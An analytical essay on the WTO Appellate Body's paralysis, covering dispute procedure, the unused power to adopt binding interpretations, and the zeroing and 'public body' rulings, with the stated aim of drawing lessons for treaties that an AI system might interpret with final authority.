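# The WTO Appellate Body paralysis and what it predicts for treaties interpreted by an AI system

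## How the WTO gave its appeals tribunal the last word

Most of the world's governments, 164 of them in 2021, agree trade rules and settle disputes about them through the World Trade Organization (WTO). From 1995 it had an appeals tribunal of seven people, the Appellate Body, whose readings of the trade agreements were in practice final. *Chronicle of a crisis foretold* (Miranda and Sánchez Miranda, 2023) counts 146 Appellate Body decisions. The tribunal lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019 because the United States, which accused it of inventing obligations, would not let the other members fill its empty seats. The United States was still blocking appointments in November 2026. The episode shows what governments do when an interpreter they cannot overrule reads a treaty in a way that one of them will not accept. It is therefore evidence about the newer idea that states might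 give an AI system the last word on what their agreement means.

### Before 1995, the loser could refuse

The WTO grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of rules that governments applied from 1948. When two GATT parties had a dispute, a panel heard the case and wrote a report. The report took legal effect only if all the parties, including the losing state, adopted it by consensus, so the loser could block it. That state could also have stopped the panel from forming, according to *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), a study for the US Congress. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) notes that reports with no hope of consensus never reached the agenda, so some of the blocking went unrecorded.

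Panels still produced 126 reports this way, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy. Its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) is the main statement of the American case. American officials were among those who wanted a tougher system in the 1980s, because other parties kept delaying cases the United States brought and blocking the panel reports.

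In 1988 the European Economic Community, forerunner of the European Union, told the other negotiators that a party with a veto was "both judge and jury in its own case", but that a party without one might be bound by obligations it had never accepted. A ruling settles one dispute and also fixes what the rule means in later ones, so a government may be willing to lose a case about steel but unwilling to have the rule on steel rewritten.

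A compromise called "consensus minus two" was reportedly almost accepted in the early 1980s. It would have let all states except the two litigants decide whether to adopt a report. Sceptics expected litigants to get friendly states to block reports for them, and an Australian delegate worried that the remaining states would not know the case well enough to judge the report's reasoning.

The negotiators of the Uruguay Round, the talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO, adopted the opposite rule, reverse consensus. A ruling now passes unless every member objects, including the winner, so the winner can block any attempt to reject it. By 2020 the members had never declined to adopt a report, according to USTR. The law professor Michael Trebilcock, whom Lamp quotes, calls this rule and the old one, which let the loser veto a ruling, "corner solutions".

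Because adoption was almost automatic, even a bad panel report would bind the loser. The Appellate Body was the safeguard against that. When Canada argued for it in 1990, it had in mind "rare cases" in which a report was so flawed that nobody should have to accept it. USTR reports that members actually appealed more than 60 percent of panel reports.

### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose an importing country puts a duty on foreign steel, and an exporting country thinks the duty breaks a WTO agreement. Their dispute falls under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), which binds every member.

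The exporter begins by asking for consultations. The importer has 10 days to reply and 30 to start talks, which are confidential, and many disputes go no further. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the exporter can ask the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), a meeting of all WTO members to handle disputes, for a panel. The importer can delay the request at one meeting, but the DSB sets up the panel at the next unless every member opposes it.

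A panel usually has three members, who are officials, lawyers or academics. They cannot be citizens of either country in the dispute unless both sides agree. If the parties cannot agree on the members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. The panel hears written and oral arguments, shows both sides a draft, and should finish in about six months, but panels often took longer. In cases that the United States brought, USTR puts the average at 330 days in 1995–2000 and 522 days in 2015–2020.

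The panel's report then goes to all members, and the DSB adopts it within 60 days unless everyone objects or either party to the dispute appeals. If one does, the DSB cannot consider the report until the appeal is over. While the Appellate Body had members, three of the seven heard each case. They could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions, and any individual opinions were anonymous. Unless the DSB rejected their report by consensus within 30 days, it adopted the report, and the parties had to accept it "unconditionally".

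If the importer loses, the recommendation is always to bring the measure into line with the agreement. If the importer cannot do so at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time", which the two sides can agree between themselves or leave to an arbitrator, with 15 months as a guideline. If it changes the duty and the exporter thinks the new version still breaks the rules, they go back to a panel, the original one if possible.

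If the importer does nothing, the exporter can seek compensation, which in the WTO means other trade benefits, such as lower tariffs on different goods, not cash. Failing that, the exporter can ask the DSB to authorise retaliation, typically higher duties on the importer's own products. Hart and Murrill set out the order for retaliation: the same sector first, then other sectors under the same agreement, and another agreement only as a last resort. The WTO cannot strike down the steel duty. The importer can keep it and accept the retaliation, though under the DSU retaliation is temporary and full compliance remains the preferred outcome.

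### What the tribunal could not do

The negotiators wrote several limits into the DSU. Under Article 3.2, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the agreements, and Article 19.2 explicitly applies the same limit to panels and the Appellate Body. Article 17.6 confines appeals to questions of law, leaving the facts to the panel. Article 17.5 limits appeals to 60 days as a general rule and "in no case" allows more than 90.

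Article 3.2 also directs the tribunal to "clarify" the agreements using the customary rules of treaty interpretation. Those rules, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. No higher body decided whether the Appellate Body had clarified a rule or added to one, so it judged that for itself in each case.

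How hard that judgment is depends on what is wrong with the text. Sometimes a word is vague. The WTO agreement on technical standards requires a "reasonable interval" before a new product regulation takes effect, and somebody has to decide how many months that is. Lamp recounts that ministers did this themselves at Doha in 2001, setting the interval at normally at least six months. Sometimes the text is silent. The DSU gives Appellate Body members four-year terms but, as Hart and Murrill point out, does not address whether a member whose term has run out may finish a pending case. The length of the term doesn't settle that question, so whoever answers it is supplying a rule. If the tribunal had held that "90 days" meant 120, it would instead have been changing a rule by contradicting the text, and few lawyers would have defended it.

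In a real dispute, the parties disagree about whether the tribunal is interpreting an existing obligation or adding a new one. A government that made no promise on some point will argue that the treaty's silence left it free to act, and that a tribunal that fills the gap takes that freedom away. Its opponent will argue that the wording already contained the obligation.

The gaps were often deliberate, too. Peter Sutherland, who had led both the GATT and the WTO, wrote in 2000 that many of them hid points where "creative ambiguity" had been the alternative to deadlock. He wanted panels to leave such gaps alone, and USTR quotes him with approval. The Appellate Body could not easily follow this advice, because Article 17.12 obliged it to address every issue of law raised in an appeal. It could not hand the question back to the members, and even a finding that the text imposed no obligation would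 decide the issue for the defendant. Some delegations had anticipated this problem during the Uruguay Round, when they spoke of a "law-creating element" in any choice between possible readings.

### How members could overrule it, and why they never did

The members did keep a power to correct the tribunal. Under Article IX:2 of the agreement that founded the WTO, they have "exclusive authority" to adopt binding interpretations, acting through their ministers or through the General Council, where all members sit. Adopting one requires the approval of three-quarters of the members, or 123 of 164. Interpretations of the main trade agreements also require a recommendation from the council that oversees the agreement. Members may not use this power to bypass the more demanding amendment procedure in Article X.

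They have never adopted such an interpretation. Ehlermann and Ehring (2005), in *The Authoritative Interpretation Under Article IX:2*, described the power as unused after ten years, and Lamp found in April 2025 that it was still unused after thirty. He found only two formal proposals, neither of them in response to a ruling. The European Communities made one in 1999, about the dispute procedure, and the United States blocked it as a disguised amendment. Korea made the other in 2020, about trade preferences for the poorest countries.

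This route is harder than the one under GATT, where a party that disliked an interpretation could block the report by objecting when it came up for adoption. A WTO member has to open a separate procedure, write a better interpretation, and win over three-quarters of the membership. In practice it has to win over every member, because WTO members have never decided anything by a contested vote. A state that has gained from a ruling has little reason to give up that gain for nothing. *Deliberative Engagement Within the World Trade Organization*, by Creamer and Godzimirska, likewise attributes the tribunals' unexpected freedom largely to deadlock and the habit of consensus.

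US negotiators intended some of this. Andrew Stoler, a senior US negotiator in the Uruguay Round, told Lamp that his side feared developing countries would use majority decisions to undo the new agreements, and so drafted Article IX "to ensure they would not be usable". This is one person's recollection from decades later, but the drafts support it. The December 1991 draft contained an unqualified power to interpret, with majority voting as the default. The three-quarters threshold, the council recommendation and the bar on disguised amendments were added later. The United States therefore helped to disable the remedy for the problem it later complained about.

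Members also had a less formal way to guide the tribunal. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means, and such an agreement needs no special procedure. In 2012 the Appellate Body treated a decision of the WTO's committee on technical standards as an agreement of this kind. Most members who reacted were alarmed, because officials had been willing to write down good practice only while nobody could cite it against them. Committees began to argue over disclaimers, and a working group of anti-dumping officials stopped producing recommendations altogether. It last met in October 2015.

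That left the tribunal to correct itself. Miranda and Sánchez Miranda argue that it could not, because it treated its past rulings as nearly binding and so had no way to drop a bad one openly. They think serious errors were occasional, and that the damage came from the tribunal's inability to undo them. In the tribunal's defense, judges who change course after one powerful government complains will look as if they gave in to pressure, as Lamp observes.

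### Rulings nobody could stop, appointments anybody could

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) appointed Appellate Body members to four-year terms and could reappoint them once. The negotiators made no exception for appointments in the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), so the DSB's default rule of consensus applied, under which a decision passes only if no WTO member present formally objects. A single government that could not block a ruling could therefore keep a seat empty by objecting, without giving a reason.

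With seven seats and four-year terms, a seat comes up for appointment or reappointment nearly twice a year on average. A WTO member that objected every time would empty the tribunal within four years of the last appointment, and would stop it hearing new appeals sooner, since each appeal needs three people. This power was far greater than the old GATT veto, which blocked one report at a time. It was also the only one that a dissatisfied member could use alone.

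USTR published its report on the Appellate Body in February 2020, two months after the United States' block on appointments had left the tribunal with too few members to hear appeals. Seven of the charges concern breaches of procedure: missing the 90-day limit, letting former members finish cases, reviewing facts, giving opinions on questions that didn't need to be answered, treating past rulings as binding precedent, declining to make recommendations about measures that had expired, and intruding on the work of other WTO bodies. The other six concern wrong readings of the agreements, nearly all of them about the duties that governments impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap, subsidised or suddenly too plentiful. In these, USTR accuses the tribunal of filling gaps in the texts with obligations "to which the United States and other WTO Members never agreed".

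The USTR document argues one side of the case. It stresses that members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of the total, and that by some analyses about 90 percent of those pursued ended in a finding against it. But the United States was also the most frequent complainant, with 124 cases by July 2021 according to Hart and Murrill, and a high loss rate is to be expected if governments mostly pursue cases they think they can win.

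The two classes of charge also require different kinds of proof. Anyone can check from the dates whether an appeal took more than 90 days. To show that the tribunal misread an agreement, USTR has to argue that its own reading is the right one, and the United States was a party to many of the cases. In a joint letter in 2016, all the living former members of the Appellate Body had made a similar point, that a government may disagree with a decision even when the tribunal has stayed within its mandate.

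## Zeroing: a dispute over what the text did not say

One of the longest-running American complaints about how the Appellate Body read the trade agreements concerns zeroing, a calculation that the agreement at issue does not mention. By February 2009 the Appellate Body had issued eight reports on it. Prusa and Vermulst, an economist and a trade lawyer who reviewed several of these rulings, call it the most litigated subject in WTO history. According to *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing*, it took up almost a fifth of all Appellate Body reports.

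### The arithmetic

A company dumps a product when it charges less for exports than it charges at home. Trade lawyers call the home price the "normal value", and the dumping margin is the normal value minus the export price. If dumped imports injure an industry in the importing country, that country's government may charge an anti-dumping duty up to the margin. In the United States, the Department of Commerce calculates the margin.

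Most exporters make many sales at different prices, and Commerce has to combine them into one figure. Suppose an exporter makes three sales of equal size. The home price is 100 each time, and the export prices are 80, 100 and 120.

| Sale | Home price | Export price | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 120 | −20 | 0 |
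| Total | 300 | 300 | 0 | 20 |

If every difference counts, the margin is 0/300, or 0 percent, so there is no dumping to put a duty on. Zeroing replaces the negative difference with zero before adding, which makes the total 20 and the margin 20/300, or 6.7 percent. Zeroing raises the margin whenever an exporter makes some sales below the home price and others above it, and never lowers it.

Each method makes some sense. An American producer that lost an order to the sale at 80 is not helped when another customer pays 120. The exporter can answer that, on average, it charged Americans the same price it charged at home.

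Authorities can zero at different stages. In "model zeroing" they average the prices within each model of a product, such as pillowcases or sheets, and then zero the models that sold abroad for more than at home. In "simple zeroing" they compare individual export sales with an average home price and zero the negative results. In the United States, importers pay a deposit when the goods arrive, and an annual review sets the duty they actually owe. Commerce used simple zeroing in these reviews.

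### What the negotiators wrote, and what they left out

The rules are in the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, which dates from the Uruguay Round. Article 2.1 defines dumping as the sale of "a product" abroad for less than its comparable price at home. Article 2.4 requires "a fair comparison" between the two prices. Article 9.3 caps the duty at the margin of dumping. Article 2.4.2 then gives three ways of making the comparison in an investigation:

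- **Average-to-average:** the authority compares the average home price with an average of "all comparable export transactions".
- **Sale-to-sale:** it compares individual home sales with individual export sales.
- **Average-to-sale:** it compares the average home price with individual export sales. It may do this only if export prices differ significantly between buyers, regions or periods, and if it explains why the two normal methods cannot deal with the pattern. Lawyers call this pattern "targeted dumping".

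The text does not settle whether a sale above the home price should offset one below it. The word "all" appears only in the description of the average-to-average method, and Article 2.1 does not specify whether "a product" means a single shipment or everything the exporter sold.

The negotiators knew about zeroing and disagreed about it. When Mexico's case against the United States reached the WTO Appellate Body in 2008, governments gave incompatible accounts of the negotiations. According to the United States, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and the Nordic countries had proposed a ban, and the European Communities, the United States and Canada had firmly opposed it. Japan replied that if the proposals were missing from the text, it was because the negotiators thought the new agreement already prohibited zeroing. The European Communities suggested that the targeted-dumping clause had been the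 compromise. The Appellate Body concluded that the negotiating papers did not settle the matter, since the proposals showed only what some of the parties had wanted.

Governments' later conduct gives the United States some support. The United States and the Europeans both kept zeroing after 1995, and USTR points out that Japan brought no challenge until the end of 2004, inferring that Japan also thought the practice was legal. That is possible, but governments have many reasons not to sue, and Japan's own account is different. *On So-Called "Targeted Dumping"* (Miyaoka 2021, in Japanese) traces the later confusion over the average-to-sale method to the negotiators' conflict and the vague wording it produced. The clause is an example of the deliberate ambiguity that Peter Sutherland described.

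The negotiators did leave an instruction for unclear wording, Article 17.6(ii), which applies only to anti-dumping cases. A panel must first interpret the agreement under the customary rules of treaty interpretation. If it then finds that a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", it must accept the national authority's measure as long as the measure rests on one of them. So a panel that thought Commerce's reading was the weaker of two permissible ones still had to rule for the United States. USTR describes this clause as key to the acceptance of the rest of the agreement and compares it to the deference that American courts show to Commerce.

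### How the ban grew

The Appellate Body first ruled on zeroing in *EC–Bed Linen*, decided on March 1, 2001, and found against the European Communities. India had challenged their duties on cotton-type bed linen. The European Communities had calculated a margin for each model and set the negative margins to zero. The Appellate Body noted that they had themselves defined all the bed linen as one product, so they needed a margin for the whole product. By zeroing some models, they had treated the prices of those models as lower than they were, and so had not taken full account of "all comparable export transactions".

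The Europeans argued that the models differed too much to be comparable. The tribunal answered that the Europeans had treated bed linen as one product because they found that all the types had the same physical characteristics, so they could not now take the opposite view. It added that a comparison with zeroing was not a "fair comparison".

The Europeans also invoked Article 17.6(ii). The tribunal answered briefly that the panel had condemned zeroing in "emphatic and unqualified" terms, so the panel evidently had not regarded the European reading as permissible and had no choice between readings to make. This answer is weak because a panel can be emphatic about which reading is best without having asked whether a second one is tenable.

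In *US–Softwood Lumber V*, on August 11, 2004, the Appellate Body applied the same reasoning to American duties on Canadian lumber. Commerce then recalculated the duties with the sale-to-sale method, which the treaty describes without the word "all", and kept zeroing. A panel accepted this in April 2006, but the Appellate Body reversed the panel that August, as Hart and Murrill recount. It held that the phrase "export prices" suggested that all the results should count, and that it would be illogical for the two normal methods to produce systematically different margins.

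The Appellate Body had extended the prohibition to the annual reviews in *US–Zeroing (EC)*, decided on April 18, 2006, relying on the cap in Article 9.3. On its reading, a margin belongs to an exporter and covers all of that exporter's sales, so the duties collected on those sales cannot total more than that margin. In the example above, the exporter's margin is zero, so a duty on the sale at 80 would exceed the cap. The Appellate Body reached the same result in *US–Zeroing (Japan)* in January 2007.

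As the ban on zeroing grew, the treaty's wording supported it less. In 2001 and 2004 the tribunal could rely on the word "all", but it could not do so for the sale-to-sale method and the reviews. USTR stresses that in 2004 the tribunal read "all comparable export transactions" as covering every model of the product, but in the Japanese case read the same phrase as covering only the sales within one model. The panel in that case had already complained that an idea from the average-to-average method had become a general ban with "no explanation of this shift".

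The United States gave up part of the practice in February 2007, when it stopped using model zeroing in average-to-average investigations. USTR acknowledges that the panels that sided with it on other points did not side with it on that method. Zeroing in reviews and under the other two methods remained in dispute.

### One shipment or all of them

The American case begins with the tribunal's holding that authorities must find a margin for the "product as a whole", a phrase that appears nowhere in the Anti-Dumping Agreement or in the GATT article it implements. Elsewhere in the GATT, "product" often has to mean a single shipment, as when customs officers value "any imported product" one consignment at a time. USTR argues that if the word always meant all of an exporter's trade, a government could charge more than its agreed maximum tariff on some shipments as long as it charged less on others,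 and nobody reads the tariff rules that way.

The United States also pointed to countries such as Canada, which set a threshold price in advance. A Canadian importer pays anti-dumping duty on shipments priced below the threshold and none on those priced above it, but the higher-priced shipments do not reduce the duty owed on the others. The agreement expressly allows such systems, and their results resemble those of zeroing. USTR concludes that the members never agreed to prohibit zeroing and that the Appellate Body invented the prohibition.

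The defense also relies on the text, but draws on more of it. Under Article 6.10, an authority must determine an individual margin for each known exporter. Other articles require it to drop a case when the margin is trivial and to weigh the injury from the total volume of dumped imports. An authority can do none of this one shipment at a time, and a word as basic as "dumping" ought to mean the same thing throughout an agreement. If dumping means an exporter's pricing across its sales, an authority that ignores the high-priced sales has not measured it. On Canada's system, the Appellate Body replied that duties on single shipments are only a way of collecting money, and that a review can follow if the duties exceed the ceiling because the threshold was wrong.

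These articles show that authorities have to add up the results of their comparisons. The parties disagreed about which results to add, which the articles do not show. Commerce also added up its results, but it counted only the positive differences.

The Americans also argued from the mathematics of the average-to-sale method, the special method for targeted dumping. Without zeroing, comparing each of the three sales with the average home price of 100 gives differences of 20, 0 and −20, which add up to 0. The average-to-average method also gives 0, because the average export price is 100. The totals always match, because subtracting each price from the same average and adding the results is the same as subtracting the average price and multiplying by the number of sales. So if zeroing is illegal everywhere, the special method seems to achieve nothing, and treaty interpreters are supposed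 to avoid readings that make a clause useless.

The Appellate Body had two replies. First, the totals match only if both methods use the same average home price, and American regulations prescribed monthly averages for targeted dumping but averages over a longer period, normally a year, for the ordinary comparison. Second, an authority could apply the special method only to the sales in the suspicious pattern. If the sale at 80 was the targeted one, Commerce could examine it alone and find dumping without zeroing anything. The tribunal also argued that if zeroing were legal under the normal methods, authorities could already catch targeted dumping with those and would not need a special one. These replies show that a general ban on zeroing need not make the clause useless, but not that the negotiators intended the clause to work that way.

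### "Cogent reasons"

By the end of 2007 some panels were openly refusing to follow the Appellate Body. In *US–Stainless Steel (Mexico)*, a panel considered the Appellate Body's rulings on zeroing in annual reviews, rejected them, and relied on earlier panel findings that the Appellate Body had reversed. Mexico appealed, asking the Appellate Body to rule again that zeroing was illegal and to find that the panel had failed in its duty by ignoring settled rulings.

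Under the existing case law, a ruling bound only the parties to the dispute. In 1996, in *Japan–Alcoholic Beverages II*, the Appellate Body held that adopted panel reports create "legitimate expectations" and that later panels should take them into account where relevant. It later applied this to its own reports, then went further and said that following its conclusions was "what would be expected from panels". On April 30, 2008, in the Mexican case, it held that security and predictability imply that "absent cogent reasons" the same legal question will get the same answer in a later case.

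The Appellate Body said it was "deeply concerned" by the panel's approach but did not find that the panel had broken a rule. The European Communities had wanted it to hold that panels must follow its rulings. Chile worried about a "vicious circle" of panel findings and appeals, but thought that panels were expected to follow the Appellate Body and remained free not to. The ruling was closer to the European position but did not quite adopt it. The Appellate Body also did not define a cogent reason. The European Communities accepted that case law could change for such a reason, but not merely because a panel disagreed with the Appellate Body. On that view, a panel convinced that the Appellate Body had misread the text had no acceptable way to act on that belief.

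This dispute shows the practical case for consistency. Mexico had to pay for an appeal to win a point that the Appellate Body had already decided twice against the same defendant. Thailand argued that if panels could ignore appeal rulings, every complainant would have to appeal, and the cost would fall hardest on developing countries. The Appellate Body added that governments write their trade laws with past rulings in mind. The members had also created a standing tribunal to review panels' legal interpretations, which suggests that they cared about consistency.

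USTR counters that no WTO agreement contains the phrase "cogent reasons" or a duty to follow earlier rulings. In 1996 the Appellate Body itself had concluded that nobody else could hold the authority to adopt interpretations, because Article IX:2 gives it exclusively to the members. Only a few governments argue a case, but if the ruling works as precedent, it affects every member, including those that had no say. USTR also points out that the Appellate Body made no finding on Mexico's complaint about the panel, so its remarks on cogent reasons decided nothing and, by its own standard, panels could ignore them.

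Panels mostly did not. USTR counts the phrase in 4 percent of panel reports from 2008 to 2013 and in 19 percent from 2014 to 2019. These figures measure the phrase's spread, but not how many panels would have ruled differently without it.

National courts also follow their own past rulings, and few people call that usurpation, but a legislature can usually pass a new law when it dislikes how a court has read the old one. WTO members had never managed to use their equivalent power, so a reading that became near-precedent was permanent in practice.

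### An end to the debate

The next case was *US–Continued Zeroing*, brought by the European Communities and decided on February 4, 2009. The panel had found the reasoning of the dissenting panels generally persuasive, but it ruled against the United States. The Appellate Body also condemned zeroing in reviews, and this time it gave a general account of Article 17.6(ii). It held that the rules of treaty interpretation "cannot contemplate interpretations with mutually contradictory results", so the American reading could not be permissible because it contradicted the Appellate Body's own.

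One of the three members added an unusually frank, anonymous separate opinion, which *The End of the Zeroing Debate?* (2009), a post on a trade law blog, reproduced the same day. The member described treaty texts as sometimes the product of "constructive ambiguity, carrying both the hopes and fears of the parties", and called the definition of dumping "inchoate". The member observed that Article 2.1 could easily have included the words "by an exporter" but does not. The member acknowledged "arguments of substance made on both sides" but wrote that "there must be an end to every great debate". The opinion added that the Appellate Body had decided the question, WTO members had adopted its reports, and governments were entitled to rely on them.

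The United States replied two weeks later, in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the February 19, 2009, DSB Meeting* (2009). It argued that if both sides had arguments of substance, Article 17.6(ii) required a ruling in its favor, and it called the tribunal's logic a "simple non sequitur". The clause presupposes that two readings can be permissible at once, one that prohibits a measure and one that allows it. If every permissible reading had to lead to the same result, the clause would have no effect. The United States added that the customary rules themselves recognise that a text can remain "ambiguous" after an interpreter has applied them.

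The separate opinion anticipated this objection. It accepted that permissible meanings might cover a range, but not one so wide that "dumping" describes both an exporter's overall pricing and a single sale. An agreement in which a basic term shifted between those meanings would be incoherent, but Article 17.6(ii) does not require that. The test is whether a national authority may adopt one of the meanings, and Commerce could have applied its own consistently. The American argument is better on this point. The tribunal never found two permissible readings of the zeroing rules because it treated its own reading as enough to exclude any that contradicted it.

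Later in 2009, the Appellate Body found in two compliance rulings that the United States was still zeroing in annual reviews. Hoekman and Wauters's *US Compliance with WTO Rulings on Zeroing in Anti-Dumping* examines both rulings. In 2011, a panel hearing a Brazilian complaint about orange juice accepted that the Appellate Body's position was "loud and clear", but doubted that zeroing broke the "fair comparison" rule. The debate then moved to the targeted-dumping clause, on which the Appellate Body had so far avoided ruling. In *US–Washing Machines* (2016), the Appellate Body held that zeroing was illegal under that clause too, and one member wrote separately on the point.

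A panel departed from that ruling on April 9, 2019. Canada had challenged the "differential pricing" method that Commerce used in 2017 to identify targeted dumping of softwood lumber. The method combined the average-to-sale comparison with zeroing. The panel held that Canada had failed to show that zeroing was illegal under that comparison, according to a passage quoted in Livingston International's *WTO Makes its Decision in the Softwood Lumber Case*. *WTO Panel Issues Mixed Decision in Softwood Lumber Dispute* (2019), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the panel treated earlier rulings as non-precedential. By USTR's count, this was the fifth panel to disagree with the Appellate Body on zeroing. Canada appealed, but the Appellate Body lost its quorum before it could rule.

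### What the text can settle

The text nearly settles the question for the average-to-average method. An authority that must use "all comparable export transactions" cannot easily justify marking some of them down, and even the panels that defended zeroing elsewhere accepted this. The words "fair comparison" provide much weaker support, because each side can describe its own method that way. Prusa and Vermulst (2009) similarly think the tribunal was arguably right about the main methods and the reviews, but overreached when it relied on "fair comparison", and possibly also when it suggested that the ban covered the targeted-dumping method.

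For the reviews and the sale-to-sale method, the text can be argued either way. Several panels applied the same rules of interpretation to the same words as the Appellate Body and reached the opposite result. The panels could all have been wrong, but the disagreement is at least evidence that Commerce's reading was tenable.

The United States is right that the members never agreed to ban zeroing, but that does not mean they agreed to allow it. Anti-dumping duties are an exception to the tariff ceilings that governments promised each other, so an exporting country can argue that the text must grant any power to charge more. The text's silence therefore does not settle whether the United States needed explicit permission to use zeroing or exporting countries needed an explicit ban to stop it.

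Article 17.6(ii) could have decided the dispute, because it gives the national authority the benefit of the doubt when a text is open to more than one reading. In fifteen years of zeroing cases, no majority of the Appellate Body ever found that the text was open in this way. The American complaint is therefore stronger about deference than about zeroing itself. A tie-breaking rule works only if the interpreter is willing to find a text open, and this would be equally true of an AI system with the last word.

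## Public body: a dispute over a vague term

The clause requiring WTO panels to accept any permissible reading covers only anti-dumping duties. The WTO's subsidy rules have no such clause, so when governments disagreed about what "public body" meant in those rules, the Appellate Body had to choose one meaning. It did so in March 2011, in a case China brought against the United States. USTR puts that interpretation first in its list of the Appellate Body's misreadings, ahead of zeroing.

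### What depends on two words

When subsidised imports injure a domestic industry, the importing country may charge a countervailing duty to offset the subsidy. Under Article 1.1 of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the Subsidies Agreement), a subsidy must involve a "financial contribution by a government or any public body", such as a grant, a loan, an uncollected tax or a supply of goods, and must confer a benefit. The agreement does not define "public body".

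Suppose a Chinese mill, mostly owned by the state, sells cheap steel to a private company that makes pipes for export. If the mill is a public body, every sale is a financial contribution, and the main question left is whether the price was too low. If the mill is a private body, the importing country must also prove that the government "entrusts or directs" it to supply the steel. The United States warned that a government could give such directions "behind closed doors".

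The United States wanted "public body" to mean any entity that a government controls in such a way that it can use the entity's resources as its own. China answered that the entity must exercise authority the government has given it to perform governmental functions. Some entities would meet both definitions, but many of China's state-owned manufacturers would meet only the American one, because the state controls them and their business is making steel or rubber.

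The case, DS379, arose from four investigations by the US Department of Commerce: two into steel pipe, one into woven sacks and one into off-road tires. Commerce treated the state-owned suppliers of steel, rubber and petrochemicals as public bodies, mainly because the state held most of their shares. In the tire investigation, it relied on broader evidence to treat state-owned banks as public bodies too. The panel upheld all these findings and adopted the American definition.

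### The same materials, read twice

In an appendix, Hart and Murrill compare the panel's reasoning with the Appellate Body's. The panel and the Appellate Body both followed the Vienna Convention's rules and looked at much the same material.

The panel found the dictionary definitions of "public" and "body" inconclusive, and the WTO Appellate Body found "a rather broad range of potential meanings". "Public" can mean belonging to the nation, which describes a state-owned steelmaker, or authorised by the community, which describes a regulator. A "body" can be a corporation or an official institution.

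The Appellate Body relied mostly on context. Straight after "a government or any public body", the agreement adds in brackets that it will call both "government". The panel thought this was only a way to avoid repeating a long phrase. The Appellate Body inferred that the two must share essential features. It used an earlier case about Canadian dairy products to define the essential feature of a government as the power to regulate, control or supervise people through lawful authority. It therefore concluded that a public body must have governmental authority too.

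The tribunal found support in the clause about private bodies, where "government" includes public bodies. A public body can therefore direct a private one, and the tribunal reasoned that giving orders requires authority. It also noted that one of the listed contributions, not collecting taxes, is inherently an act of government. These arguments are weak because the list covers the combined powers of governments and public bodies, so a public body need not be able to do everything on it. A state bank can make a loan even if it can't waive a tax or give anyone orders.

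The United States objected that an entity with governmental authority is already part of the government, which would make the words "or any public body" redundant. USTR also proposes that the feature governments and public bodies share is the ability to convey public money. Article 1.1 is about conveying value, and a state-owned company can do that just as a ministry can, whether or not it regulates anyone. In an agreement about subsidies, this reading is at least as natural as the tribunal's. The shared label shows that governments and public bodies have something in common, but it doesn't establish which feature that is.

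The panel feared that a narrow definition would undermine the agreement's purpose by letting governments subsidize through companies they controlled. The Appellate Body replied that the agreement restrains countervailing duties as well as subsidies, and that the clause on private bodies already deals with evasion. It added that too broad a definition would let investigators skip proving that the government directed the company, as that clause requires. It concluded that the agreement's purpose favored neither side.

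China's other main argument relied on a source outside trade law, the articles on state responsibility for wrongful acts that the International Law Commission, a UN body, completed in 2001. Under Article 5, a state is responsible for the conduct of an entity that is not a state organ if the law empowers the entity to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. The official commentary adds that state ownership is not decisive. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties, and the tribunal found that the essence of Article 5 matched its own reading.

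The United States doubted that all the details of these articles had become binding custom, a point the tribunal left open because its conclusion did not depend on Article 5. Japan pointed out that Article 5 neither uses nor defines the term "public body". Article 5 is also an imperfect match for the Subsidies Agreement, because it depends on what the entity was doing at the time, whereas all of a public body's loans and sales can count under the Agreement.

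Under the Appellate Body's final definition, an entity is a public body only if it "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". USTR reports that Michael Cartland, Gérard Depayre and Jan Woznowski, who all took part in the Uruguay Round negotiations on subsidies, later called the analysis "internally contradictory". Hart and Murrill more cautiously use the case to show that the accepted rules of interpretation can produce conflicting answers when a term is vague. They suggest that both tribunals may have been hindered by hearing only the two definitions that the parties proposed.

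### What investigators had to prove

The test was less strict than the definition suggests. A law that expressly gives an entity governmental authority is enough but not necessary. In some circumstances, evidence that a government exercises "meaningful control" over an entity can also show that it has that authority, but majority ownership alone cannot.

In DS379, Commerce's findings on the manufacturers failed. Commerce had sometimes used a test with five factors: ownership, government presence on the board, control over activities, pursuit of government policy and creation by statute. China asked for that test, and in three of the four investigations Commerce replied that it had too little evidence to apply it. At the hearing, the United States acknowledged that Commerce had asked about ownership but not about the other factors.

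The evidence was enough to treat the banks as public bodies. Commerce could point to near-complete state ownership of the sector, government-appointed chief executives and a law that required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies".

Later panels had trouble applying the test. In 2014, in a case about Indian steel, the Appellate Body repeated its definition and, as USTR reads it, suggested that investigators must show the government actually exercised control. A panel hearing a Turkish complaint about pipes then treated a government's ability to intervene in a company's key decisions as irrelevant. It wanted proof of actual control over the subsidy in question, and thought that commercial behavior could rule out a public body finding. USTR objects that a government could then shield a company by letting it do some ordinary business. Turkey had supported defining a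 public body by government control in DS379, when China was the exporter.

China brought a second large case, DS437, in 2012. Two years later a panel rejected Commerce's public body findings in 12 investigations. Commerce collected what USTR called a "massive amount of record evidence", reached the same conclusion and kept the duties. In March 2018 a compliance panel found that China had not shown the new findings to be unlawful. The Appellate Body upheld that finding on July 16, 2019, as Raja (2019) reported for the Third World Network.

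The Appellate Body rejected China's argument that investigators must connect each sale or loan to a particular government function. It held that investigators must examine the entity's core characteristics and its relationship with the government, in light of the country's legal and economic conditions. Once they have shown that the entity is a public body, they need not repeat the analysis for every transaction. This met part of the American objection to the Turkish ruling.

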